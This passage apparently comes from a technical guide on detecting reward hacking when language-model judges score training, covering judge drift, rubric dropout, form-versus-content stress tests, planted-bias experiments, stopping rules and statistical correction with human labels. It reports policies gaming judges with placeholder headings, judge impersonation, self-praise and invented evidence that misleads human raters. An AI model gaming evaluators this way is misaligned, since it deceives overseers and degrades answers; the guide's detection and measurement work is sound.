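| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

OS-Themis's pass rate was 16.9 points below the program's at the start and 13.9 points below it at the end. The gap hardly changed, which is what a stricter standard would produce. When CUAJudge was the reward model instead, the policy improved by almost the same amount as measured by the program, but the gain measured by CUAJudge was nearly four times as large as the gain measured by OS-Themis.

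In a training run without reward hacking, the gap between the two scores should stay roughly constant. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports such a run, in which the reward was a judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct. Over 25,600 of the policy's own answers, the gap between reward and true accuracy stayed flat, and the average reward never exceeded the accuracy.

This comparison assumes that the judges stay the same, but a company can update a judge behind an API without notice. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) keeps a fixed set of human-labelled responses and has the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. If its scores move away from the human labels, the judge has changed. This method detected a silent version update in all 60 test runs and never attributed the change to the system under evaluation. A common statistical test that uses only the recent scores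 raised false alarms in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed. For a finished training run, it is simpler to save the responses from every checkpoint and have one version of the judge score them all together.

### The two curves in Rubric Dropout

*Rubric Dropout*, from August 2026, tracks two judges' scores during training on rubrics. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the checking judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much per token. Every 20 steps, both scored the policy's responses to the same test prompts using the same rubrics, none of which had appeared in training.

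For a Qwen3-8B policy trained on medical questions, the two scores rose together at first. The checking score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 points to 44. The policies trained on science questions declined more steeply. The table gives each policy's highest checking score and its average over steps 400 to 600:

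| Policy size | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

Some of the medical decline may be noise, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high by chance. If a policy stayed the same for 30 evaluations and each had a random error of one point, its best score would on average be two points too high. The medical scores fell by 3 to 5 points and the science scores by 16 to 22, so noise of this size cannot explain the science results. Scores also fell at all three sizes in both domains.

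The researchers argue that a difference in standards cannot explain the pattern either. Suppose that the checking score is the true quality plus a fixed bias b. Between two checkpoints, b cancels:

(quality₂ + b) − (quality₁ + b) = quality₂ − quality₁.

A falling score means falling quality if the judge's bias is the same for every response, but few known biases are like that. They usually depend on a feature of the response, such as its length or layout. Suppose that a checking judge deducts 20 points from any long answer, that the developers do not mind long answers, and that training raises the share of long answers from 10% to 90%. The average deduction grows from 2 points to 18, so the checking score falls by 16 points even though neither the quality of the answers nor the judge's rule has changed.

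*Rubric Dropout* acknowledges this limit. Its claims would hold under a constant bias but not under one that varies with the policy's outputs, so the researchers also examined the verdicts and the responses. At the end of the medical run, the training judge gave credit and the checking judge did not for 41.5% of the criteria, while the reverse happened for 2.5%. A uniformly stricter checking judge would also produce such one-sided disagreement, so this adds little evidence of gaming.

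The responses are better evidence. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which few readers would consider a legitimate difference in taste. In science, every late response also reached the length limit, which probably cut many of them off and may explain part of the steep decline there.

The paper's remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then earns no reward when that criterion is left out. With about half the criteria removed, the 8-billion-parameter policy's checking score late in training was 2.0 points higher in medicine and 7.0 points higher in science. The medical gain is uncertain because two runs of this method with the 4-billion-parameter policy differed by more than that, averaging 23.1% and 26.2%.

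In the same comparison, the training reward in medicine averaged 98.0% with the ordinary method and 97.6% with criteria removed. Both averages were too close to the maximum for the reward to separate the two policies, and choosing by reward would have selected the one that the stronger judge rated lower.

### Changing form and content separately

If a judge's preference for a certain layout explains the gain, changing the layout should remove it. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turn this idea into a procedure:

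1. The judge scores a response.
2. A program makes five versions with a different layout, for example by removing headings or turning paragraphs into bullet points. Their length stays within 5% of the original.
3. It makes five more versions that keep the layout but paraphrase the text or extract its key information.
4. Automatic tests reject versions whose meaning has drifted too far.
5. The judge scores the remaining versions, and the developer calculates the average loss of score from each kind of change.

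If Δ_form and Δ_content are these two losses, the test statistic is

G = Δ_form / (Δ_form + Δ_content + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose that a response scores 8.2, its versions with a new layout average 7.0, and its versions with new wording average 7.8. The losses are 1.2 and 0.4, so G is 0.75. The researchers flag a response when G exceeds 0.6.

They tested the method on 1,200 responses that people had labelled, covering summaries, instruction following, safety and long answers with citations. They report a precision of 74.2% (people agreed with about three quarters of the flags) and a recall of 78.6% (the share of gamed responses that the method found). They report the same two figures for summaries judged by GPT-4. The full framework adds two other detectors, and in the paper's comparison of methods over all 1,200 responses it has a precision of 71.7%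 and a recall of 75.2%.

Precision would be much lower if gaming were rare. People judged 17.1% of the test responses to be gamed, so the reported figures imply that the method wrongly flagged about 6% of the others. If only 2% of a policy's responses were gamed, the same error rates would give a precision of about 22%.

G can also be high when both losses are small. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning should barely change a good judge's score, so Δ_content may be close to zero even for an excellent answer. Losses of 0.05 for form and 0.01 for content, for example, give a G of 0.83. Δ_content can even be negative. In one of the paper's examples, the losses are 0.31 and −0.12, which puts G at 1.63, outside its stated range of 0 to 1. A developer should therefore look at both losses as well as G, and could add versions of the answer that leave out an important fact.

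The stress test mainly finds exploits that depend on form. Alone, it caught 12% to 18% of responses with confident falsehoods, flattery or invented citations. A tracker that detects falling correlation between judge scores and human ratings caught 67% to 71% of them, but it needs those ratings. Disagreement between judges was a weaker signal than the full framework, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.66 compared with 0.73.

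To find out why two judges disagree, a developer can have both score responses from before and after training, then remove the layout the model adopted during training and score the responses again. If the gain under the training judge disappears and the checking judge's score barely changes, layout explains much of the disagreement. Someone must still decide whether the layout helps readers, because rewarding clear headings may be a reasonable standard.

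### Planting a bias on purpose

In an ordinary run, nobody knows for certain whether hacking has occurred or when it began. Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, released in June 2026, so that they would know. They used

training reward = clean score + 0.5 · b,

where the clean score comes from a judge with a normal rubric, and b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a blessing or reassuring phrase, self-praise and a fixed layout. The researchers trained a Qwen3-4B policy with each feature on instruction-following and health prompts, which gave eight runs.

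They counted hacking as having started once two conditions were met. The average bonus had to reach 0.08 to 0.12, meaning 16% to 24% of all responses had the feature, and the feature had to appear in 15% to 30% of the highest-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of these thresholds and used the most common starting step.

Hacking began as early as step 68, with reassuring phrases in health answers, and as late as step 478, with self-praise in instruction following. It never began in two of the eight runs. A feature tended to spread sooner if it was more common in good answers during the first 60 steps, probably because training reinforced the feature along with answer quality. Self-praise was initially more common in poor answers and took more than 450 steps to spread on both datasets, so a developer who stopped checking at step 300 would have missed it.

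The starting step shows when a shortcut became common, not when quality began to fall. The clean score also comes from a model with its own biases. But developers can use the design to test their own checks. They can add a known bonus to a copy of the training judge, train a policy on it, and see whether the checking judge's score diverges from the reward. If it doesn't, agreement between the two judges in the real run is weak evidence that the policy is sound.

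Wang and colleagues used the six runs with hacking to test whether an AI agent could find when the hacking began from training logs. The agent had the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but no information about the planted feature. It compared early and late responses, proposed a possible shortcut, counted how often it appeared and narrowed down the starting step. The best version's estimate was within 16 steps of the actual start in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth, where a fixed layout had spread gradually. Simpler monitors that examined each sampled step on its own missed the hacking in three of the six runs, even when they also had the scores. Because all six runs contained hacking, the test did not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

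### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues devised a measure that needs no checking judge. It uses the probabilities the policy assigns to text, with and without the rubric in its instructions.

At each checkpoint, the policy receives 300 prompts together with their rubrics and writes ten responses to each. The researchers then calculate how probable each response is when the policy has the rubric and when it has only the prompt. The self-internalization gap is

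Δ = average of [log π(o | x) − log π(o | x, C)] per token,

where x is the prompt, C is the rubric, o is a response written with the rubric, and π is the policy's probability. The gap is normally negative, because the policy finds these responses more likely when it has the rubric. If the average log-probability is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, Δ is −0.3, so a typical token is e^(−0.3), or 74%, as probable without the rubric. As the policy learns to write such responses unprompted, Δ rises towards zero.

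In the four main runs, Δ correlated with the score from the panel of three stronger judges at 0.91 to 0.97. Any two curves that rise and then level off will correlate strongly, so the position of the peak is more useful evidence. In every run, Δ peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score. With the weak training judge, Δ levelled off or fell after the middle of training, while the judge's own score kept rising almost to the end.

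The measure would be misleading if the responses written with the rubric got worse during training, since the policy could then match them without improving. Mahmoud and colleagues checked for this in the two runs with the weak judge. In medicine, the panel's score for these responses stayed between 0.75 and 0.83, always at least 0.45 above its score for the policy's ordinary responses. Length doesn't explain the result either, because responses grew most in the runs where Δ stopped rising.

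Choosing the checkpoint where Δ peaked kept medical policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters within 0.13 percentage points of the best panel score. Choosing by the training score left them 0.45 to 1.81 points below it, so the benefit of using Δ was consistent but small.

Δ can help separate progress on the rubric from exploitation of a weak grader, but it cannot show whether the rubric rewards the wrong things. In the runs with the stronger training judge, Δ kept rising to the end, yet judges without the rubric preferred the starting model.

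### When should training stop?

A developer who tracks a checking score during training can stop the run when the score falls. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) end a run after the score falls twice in a row and keep the best checkpoint. In their main test, this rule stopped 99.3% of hacking runs and 1.5% of healthy ones, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were hacking. A rule based on the training loss levelling off stopped only 38.3% of hacking runs and 24.7% of healthy ones.

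In the simulated training curves, healthy runs kept rising and hacking runs peaked and then fell, so they were easy to tell apart. Real policies often reach a plateau, where two falls in a row are common by chance. If quality is constant and each evaluation has independent noise, the probability that three successive scores are in falling order is one in six. The rule would stop such a run 52% of the time within six evaluations and more than 99% of the time within 30. Requiring more falls would make these chance stops rarer, but in the simulation the rule hardly ever stopped a run when it required four.

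Stopping on a plateau does little harm if the developer keeps the best checkpoint, but a plateau is not evidence of hacking. When evaluations are frequent, a safer rule is to compare the average of the last five scores with the average of the best earlier five, and stop if it has dropped by more than the margin of error. The developer should then score the chosen checkpoint on new prompts, because its original score was probably lucky.

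### What to check first

Developers should read the outputs first, because this takes little time and may settle the question. They can compare the responses that the training judge scored highest late in training with the starting policy's responses to the same prompts. Kenton and colleagues trained a policy on a judge's votes alone, and by 60% of the way through training almost every answer impersonated either the judge or a critic. Reading the answers would have exposed this quickly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic prompt optimizer learned to wrap every explanation in a stock preamble full of keywords the judge favored. Once a reader notices such a pattern, a program can count how often it appears at each checkpoint. If it becomes more common just as the two scores diverge, hacking is the likely explanation.

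If reading doesn't explain the disagreement, developers can add a third judge that helps separate the remaining explanations. Taking a majority vote is risky because judges share errors. It is more informative to give the training judge's model the checking judge's instructions. If this new judge agrees with the checking judge, the disagreement comes mainly from the instructions, so the developers must decide which standard they want. If it still agrees with the training judge, the disagreement probably comes from how the two models interpret the responses.

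The remaining disagreements need human labels. The labellers should see responses from both before and after training, without knowing which is which or how the judges scored them. Suppose that they label 100 cases from each policy in which the training judge accepted a response and the checking judge rejected it, and that they side with the training judge in 50 of the cases from before training. The number from after training then points to an explanation:

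- If it drops to 20, the training judge is accepting more bad answers, as reward hacking would predict.
- If it stays near 50 and disagreements are no more frequent, the judges probably differ in much the same way as before.
- If it rises to 80, the checking judge is rejecting good answers of a new kind.

With 100 labels from each policy, a difference of 30 points is well outside the margin of error, which is about 12 points.

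Developers often also use such labels to improve a judge's instructions, but they then need fresh labels to measure the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports adjusting a judge's instructions until it matched human labels exactly in 80% of cases from 15 project directories. With the same instructions, the judge matched exactly in only 51.9% of cases on the full set of 54 repositories. The labellers should also receive some responses on which the judges agree, because an exploit that works on both judges will not appear among the disagreements.

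## How can human labels correct a judge's estimate?

Human labels can settle individual disagreements between judges and correct a judge's overall score. To correct the score, developers have people label a small sample of responses, compare those labels with the judge's verdicts, and use the difference to adjust the judge's score on a much larger sample.

A before-and-after comparison needs this correction too, because the judge's errors cancel only if training does not change how often it makes them.

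Suppose that half of a policy's responses are acceptable both before and after training, and that the judge always accepts 90% of the good ones. It rejects 80% of the bad ones before training. The policy then learns to make bad responses more convincing, and the judge rejects only 65%. The pass rates are

before: 0.5 · 0.90 + 0.5 · 0.20 = 55%

after: 0.5 · 0.90 + 0.5 · 0.35 = 62.5%.

The pass rate has risen by 7.5 points, but the policy is no better. With 2,000 responses from each policy, the margin of error would be about 3 points, so the false gain would appear statistically significant.

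### Correcting for sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is the share of good responses that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad responses that it rejects. In Zhou's formula for the gap between pass rate and accuracy, they are 1 − FNR and 1 − FPR. Solving that formula for θ, the true share of good responses, gives the correction:

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

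Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language model judges, with the two rates estimated from human labels.

The result depends on which policy's responses people have labelled:

| | Pass rate | Corrected with labels from the old policy | Corrected with labels from the policy being scored |
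|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| After training | 62.5% | 60.7% | 50.0% |
| Gain | 7.5 points | 10.7 points | 0 |

Correcting with the old labels makes the false gain larger, because the correction still uses a specificity of 80% and dividing by 0.7 magnifies the error. Fresh human labels on the trained policy's outputs remove the false gain entirely.

Correction also matters when the judge's error rates stay constant, because a real gain of 10 points would then raise the measured pass rate by only 7.

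The labels add their own uncertainty. With m₁ labelled good responses, m₀ labelled bad ones and n judge verdicts, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where p is the pass rate, q₁ is sensitivity and q₀ is specificity. If people label 100 good and 100 bad responses from the trained policy, the margin of error is 10 points even with unlimited judge verdicts. If they simply labelled 200 random responses and nobody used the judge, it would be 6.9 points.

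Lee and colleagues show that when a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the corrected score is more precise than the human labels alone only if both rates exceed about 85%. Even at 90%, it is more precise only if the true share of good responses is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, where judging was easier.

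They also prove that the formula remains unbiased if the share of good responses changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. This suits a developer who scores successive batches of similar data, but constant error rates are a risky assumption after a model has been trained against the judge. In Zhou's experiment, for example, the Gemma judge's specificity fell from 24% to 8%.

### Prediction-powered inference

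Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It adds two averages:

estimate = average judge score on many responses + average (human score − judge score) on a few.

The labelled responses must be a random sample from the policy being scored. Suppose the judge scores 5,000 responses from the trained policy and accepts 62.5% of them. People and the judge both score another 200, of which people accept 50% and the judge accepts 62.5%. The judge's acceptance rate is 12.5 points too high on the labelled sample, so subtracting 12.5 points from its rate on the large sample gives a corrected estimate of 50%.

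With N judge scores and n human labels, the variance is

Var(judge score)/N + Var(human score − judge score)/n.

In the example, the variance of the corrected estimate is 0.234/5,000 + 0.209/200, which gives a margin of error of 6.5 points. The 200 human labels alone would give 6.9 points, so the 5,000 judge verdicts narrow the margin very little. The judge makes so many errors that the difference between its score and the human score varies almost as much as the human score does (a variance of 0.209, compared with 0.25).

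A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it is unreliable:

estimate = human average + λ · (judge average on the large sample − judge average on the labelled sample).

The best λ is Cov(human score, judge score) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(judge score)]. Here it is 0.56, which reduces the margin to 5.8 points. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the human labels, λ is zero and the estimate is just the human average.

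Without a judge, a developer would need 1,067 human labels to reach a margin of error of 3 points for this policy. With unlimited judge verdicts, the developer would need 894 labels using the basic method or 723 using the weighted one.

Measuring a gain takes more labels because each policy needs its own. A 5-point margin of error on the difference between the two policies requires about 770 labels per policy without the judge and about 450 with the weighted method, if the samples are independent. Reusing the old policy's labels for the new policy would leave the false gain of 7.5 points unchanged, because the judge's score was 5 points too high before training and the correction would subtract the same 5 points from both scores.

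The method also works for win rates, with people and the judge comparing the same pairs of responses. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.3% of human preferences in Chatbot Arena data. If a judge with that accuracy compared two equally good models and erred equally often in favor of each, it would reduce the number of human labels needed from 100 to about 87.

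### A correction that made the comparison worse

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested these corrections on two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, whose true accuracies were known. They answered questions from MMLU-Pro, and two judges marked the answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The table gives the estimates of its lead, in percentage points:

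| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, one shared set of labels | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, separate labels | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw verdicts ranked the wrong model higher, and correcting them with shared labels made the error much larger. The 95% intervals for all four estimates excluded zero, so a developer would have been confident in the wrong conclusion. Using separate labels for each model removed that false confidence, but the intervals from the sensitivity formula were about 100 points wide. PPI++ ranked the right model higher but estimated its lead at about three times the true size.

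Fiedler recommends checking Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. A judge with a J of 1 makes no errors, and one with a J of 0 accepts good and bad answers equally often. Mistral Large had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's biology answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, which is a strong reason not to use one correction for both.

The warning does not always appear. In mathematics, the difference in J between the two models was small enough to be chance, and their true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. Shared labels still gave Qwen a lead of 5.7 to 8.9 points, with intervals that excluded zero, while PPI++ came within about a point of the true difference. Two versions of one policy may start with more similar error rates than two unrelated models, but a developer cannot know how much those rates have diverged during training without labelling responses from both.

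Fiedler's advice for published results is to:

- state whether the scores are raw or corrected, and by which method
- report how many labels the correction used and which model's responses they cover
- give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals
- give the difference in J when comparing models
- make a weaker claim when these figures are poor, instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.

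A judge may also make more errors on some kinds of responses than its average error rates suggest. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes an estimator that allows the judge's error rates to differ between groups of responses. This could help if, for example, a judge is reliable on short answers but accepts too many long ones, and training has made the answers longer.

### How many labels can a judge save?

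More judge verdicts can't reduce the need for human labels indefinitely. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. However many responses the judge scores, it can at most multiply the effective number of human labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²).

For the trained policy in the running example, ρ² is 0.32 and the limit is 1.48. This limit applies to every unbiased method that uses pass-or-fail scores and a random sample of labels.

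Their main result is that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the answers of the policy it grades. Such a judge saves at most half of the labels. A developer can easily end up with such a judge, because training may make a policy better than its judge, as it did in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

High agreement with people does not ensure even that saving. Suppose that a policy gives 900 good answers and 100 bad ones, and that three judges each agree with people on 90% of them:

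| Judge | Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted | Human labels still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | 100 | 0 | 56% |
| Balanced | 50 | 50 | 80% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 100 | 100% |

The judge that accepts everything saves no labels, because its verdicts don't help tell good answers from bad ones. The strict judge is more useful even though it rejects 100 good answers, because everything it accepts is good.

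A judge can save more human labels when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many errors as the policy, for example, the theoretical limit is a factor of four. Selecting which outputs to label, instead of sampling them at random, may also help a little. But in Dorner and colleagues' tests of pass-or-fail scores on MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor was often far below two, and it reached two or more only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat.

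They also describe a case where uncorrected judging reverses the result. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the answer key. Before training, a policy answers those 80 correctly plus 5 of the other 20. After training, it answers the same 80 correctly plus 15 of the other 20. On the questions the judge got wrong, every correct answer counts as an error, so the policy's judged score falls from 95 to 85 while its true score rises from 85 to 95. Human labels on a random sample would reveal the mistake, but with only 50 labels per policy, the margin of error would be larger than the gain.

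### People and judges evaluating the same policy

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* is an early example of people checking policies trained with AI feedback. The researchers trained one small PaLM 2 policy on preferences from a larger PaLM 2 model and another on human preferences. Human raters then ranked responses from both policies and the starting policy, without ties.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue | Dialogue, adjusted for length |
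|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against starting policy | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human feedback against starting policy | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

People preferred both trained policies to the starting policy and had no clear preference between the two. This is good evidence that AI feedback improved the responses, by these raters' standards, about as much as human feedback did. But the trained policies' summaries were about a quarter longer, and adjusting for length reduced the lead on summaries from 21 points above an even split to 9. The raters may therefore have favored longer responses, as many judges do.

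The researchers also used a language model as a judge. They selected four high-reward checkpoints from each run, had the judge compare their responses with the starting policy's, and read about a dozen responses themselves before choosing one checkpoint. The human ratings confirmed that the chosen checkpoint was good, but not that the judge's win rate was accurate.

The study also includes a case where choosing between two policies by reward-model accuracy would have picked the worse one. The researchers trained one reward model on labels from a basic prompt and another on labels from a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning. The first matched human preferences more often (77.9% of the time, compared with 74.2%), but people preferred the policy trained with the second in 59% of direct comparisons, or 55% after adjusting for length.

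The question put to an evaluator matters. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of responses with the evaluator's top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. By a separate measure, on a benchmark of shopping advice, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Correcting a judge to match satisfaction ratings would not have revealed these changes.

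### When the human labels are wrong

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth, but people disagree. Earlier researchers had estimated that human raters agreed on 73% to 77% of the Reddit summary comparisons, while the best PaLM 2 judge in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* matched the human labels 78% of the time. If the disagreements are random, it is usually better to have one person label each of 600 responses than to have three people label each of 200.

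Labels also vary with who provides them. In *EuroExec* (2026), experts evaluated models on executives' decisions. The paper acknowledges that another panel would have produced different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes harder once the original experts are no longer available. A developer should therefore have the same people label the old and new policies' responses.

Whether a judge saves money depends on how much the labels cost. In 2023, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated that a human preference label cost $0.67 and a GPT-4 label $0.06. At those prices, reducing the human labels from 1,067 to 723 would save about $230, enough for only about 3,800 judge verdicts. Judges are much better value when human labels require an expert or take a long time.

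People, like a judge, can become less accurate as the policy changes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers. One policy answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The researchers trained the first policy with one of two reward models and rewarded the second for passing two simple tests. In about 150 hours of work, 45 people then judged answers from before and after training, with 3 minutes for each question and 10 for each program. They earned more for correct decisions.

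| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After training, the policies invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. Correcting a judge with these raters' labels would have confirmed the false gain.

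The human raters also seem to share errors, as judges do. On the programming task, the raters' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with actual correctness.

Later work cast doubt on how much these results show about ordinary training. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 conference paper, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reran part of the experiment. They found that the software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models did not receive the stories at all. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and learned to be persuasive instead.

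When Chandna and colleagues used full stories, a newer Llama model and prompts that asked for reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training with the general reward model. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming experiment. About a third of the programming problems had inputs that were cut short, but the researchers doubt that this explains most of the effect there.

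In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues argue that many developers also have to shorten inputs, and that withholding the stories simulates raters who have no time to read them. That defence is reasonable for some training runs, but the original paper did not explain these choices. The experiment still shows that people can accept more wrong answers from a policy after training, and so credit it with an improvement that never happened. It does not show how often this happens when the policy and reward model have the information they need.

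Developers can test their own raters by having them rate responses with known errors from the model before and after training. If the raters accept 30% of the faulty responses from before training and 48% of those from after, their approval ratings also need correcting.
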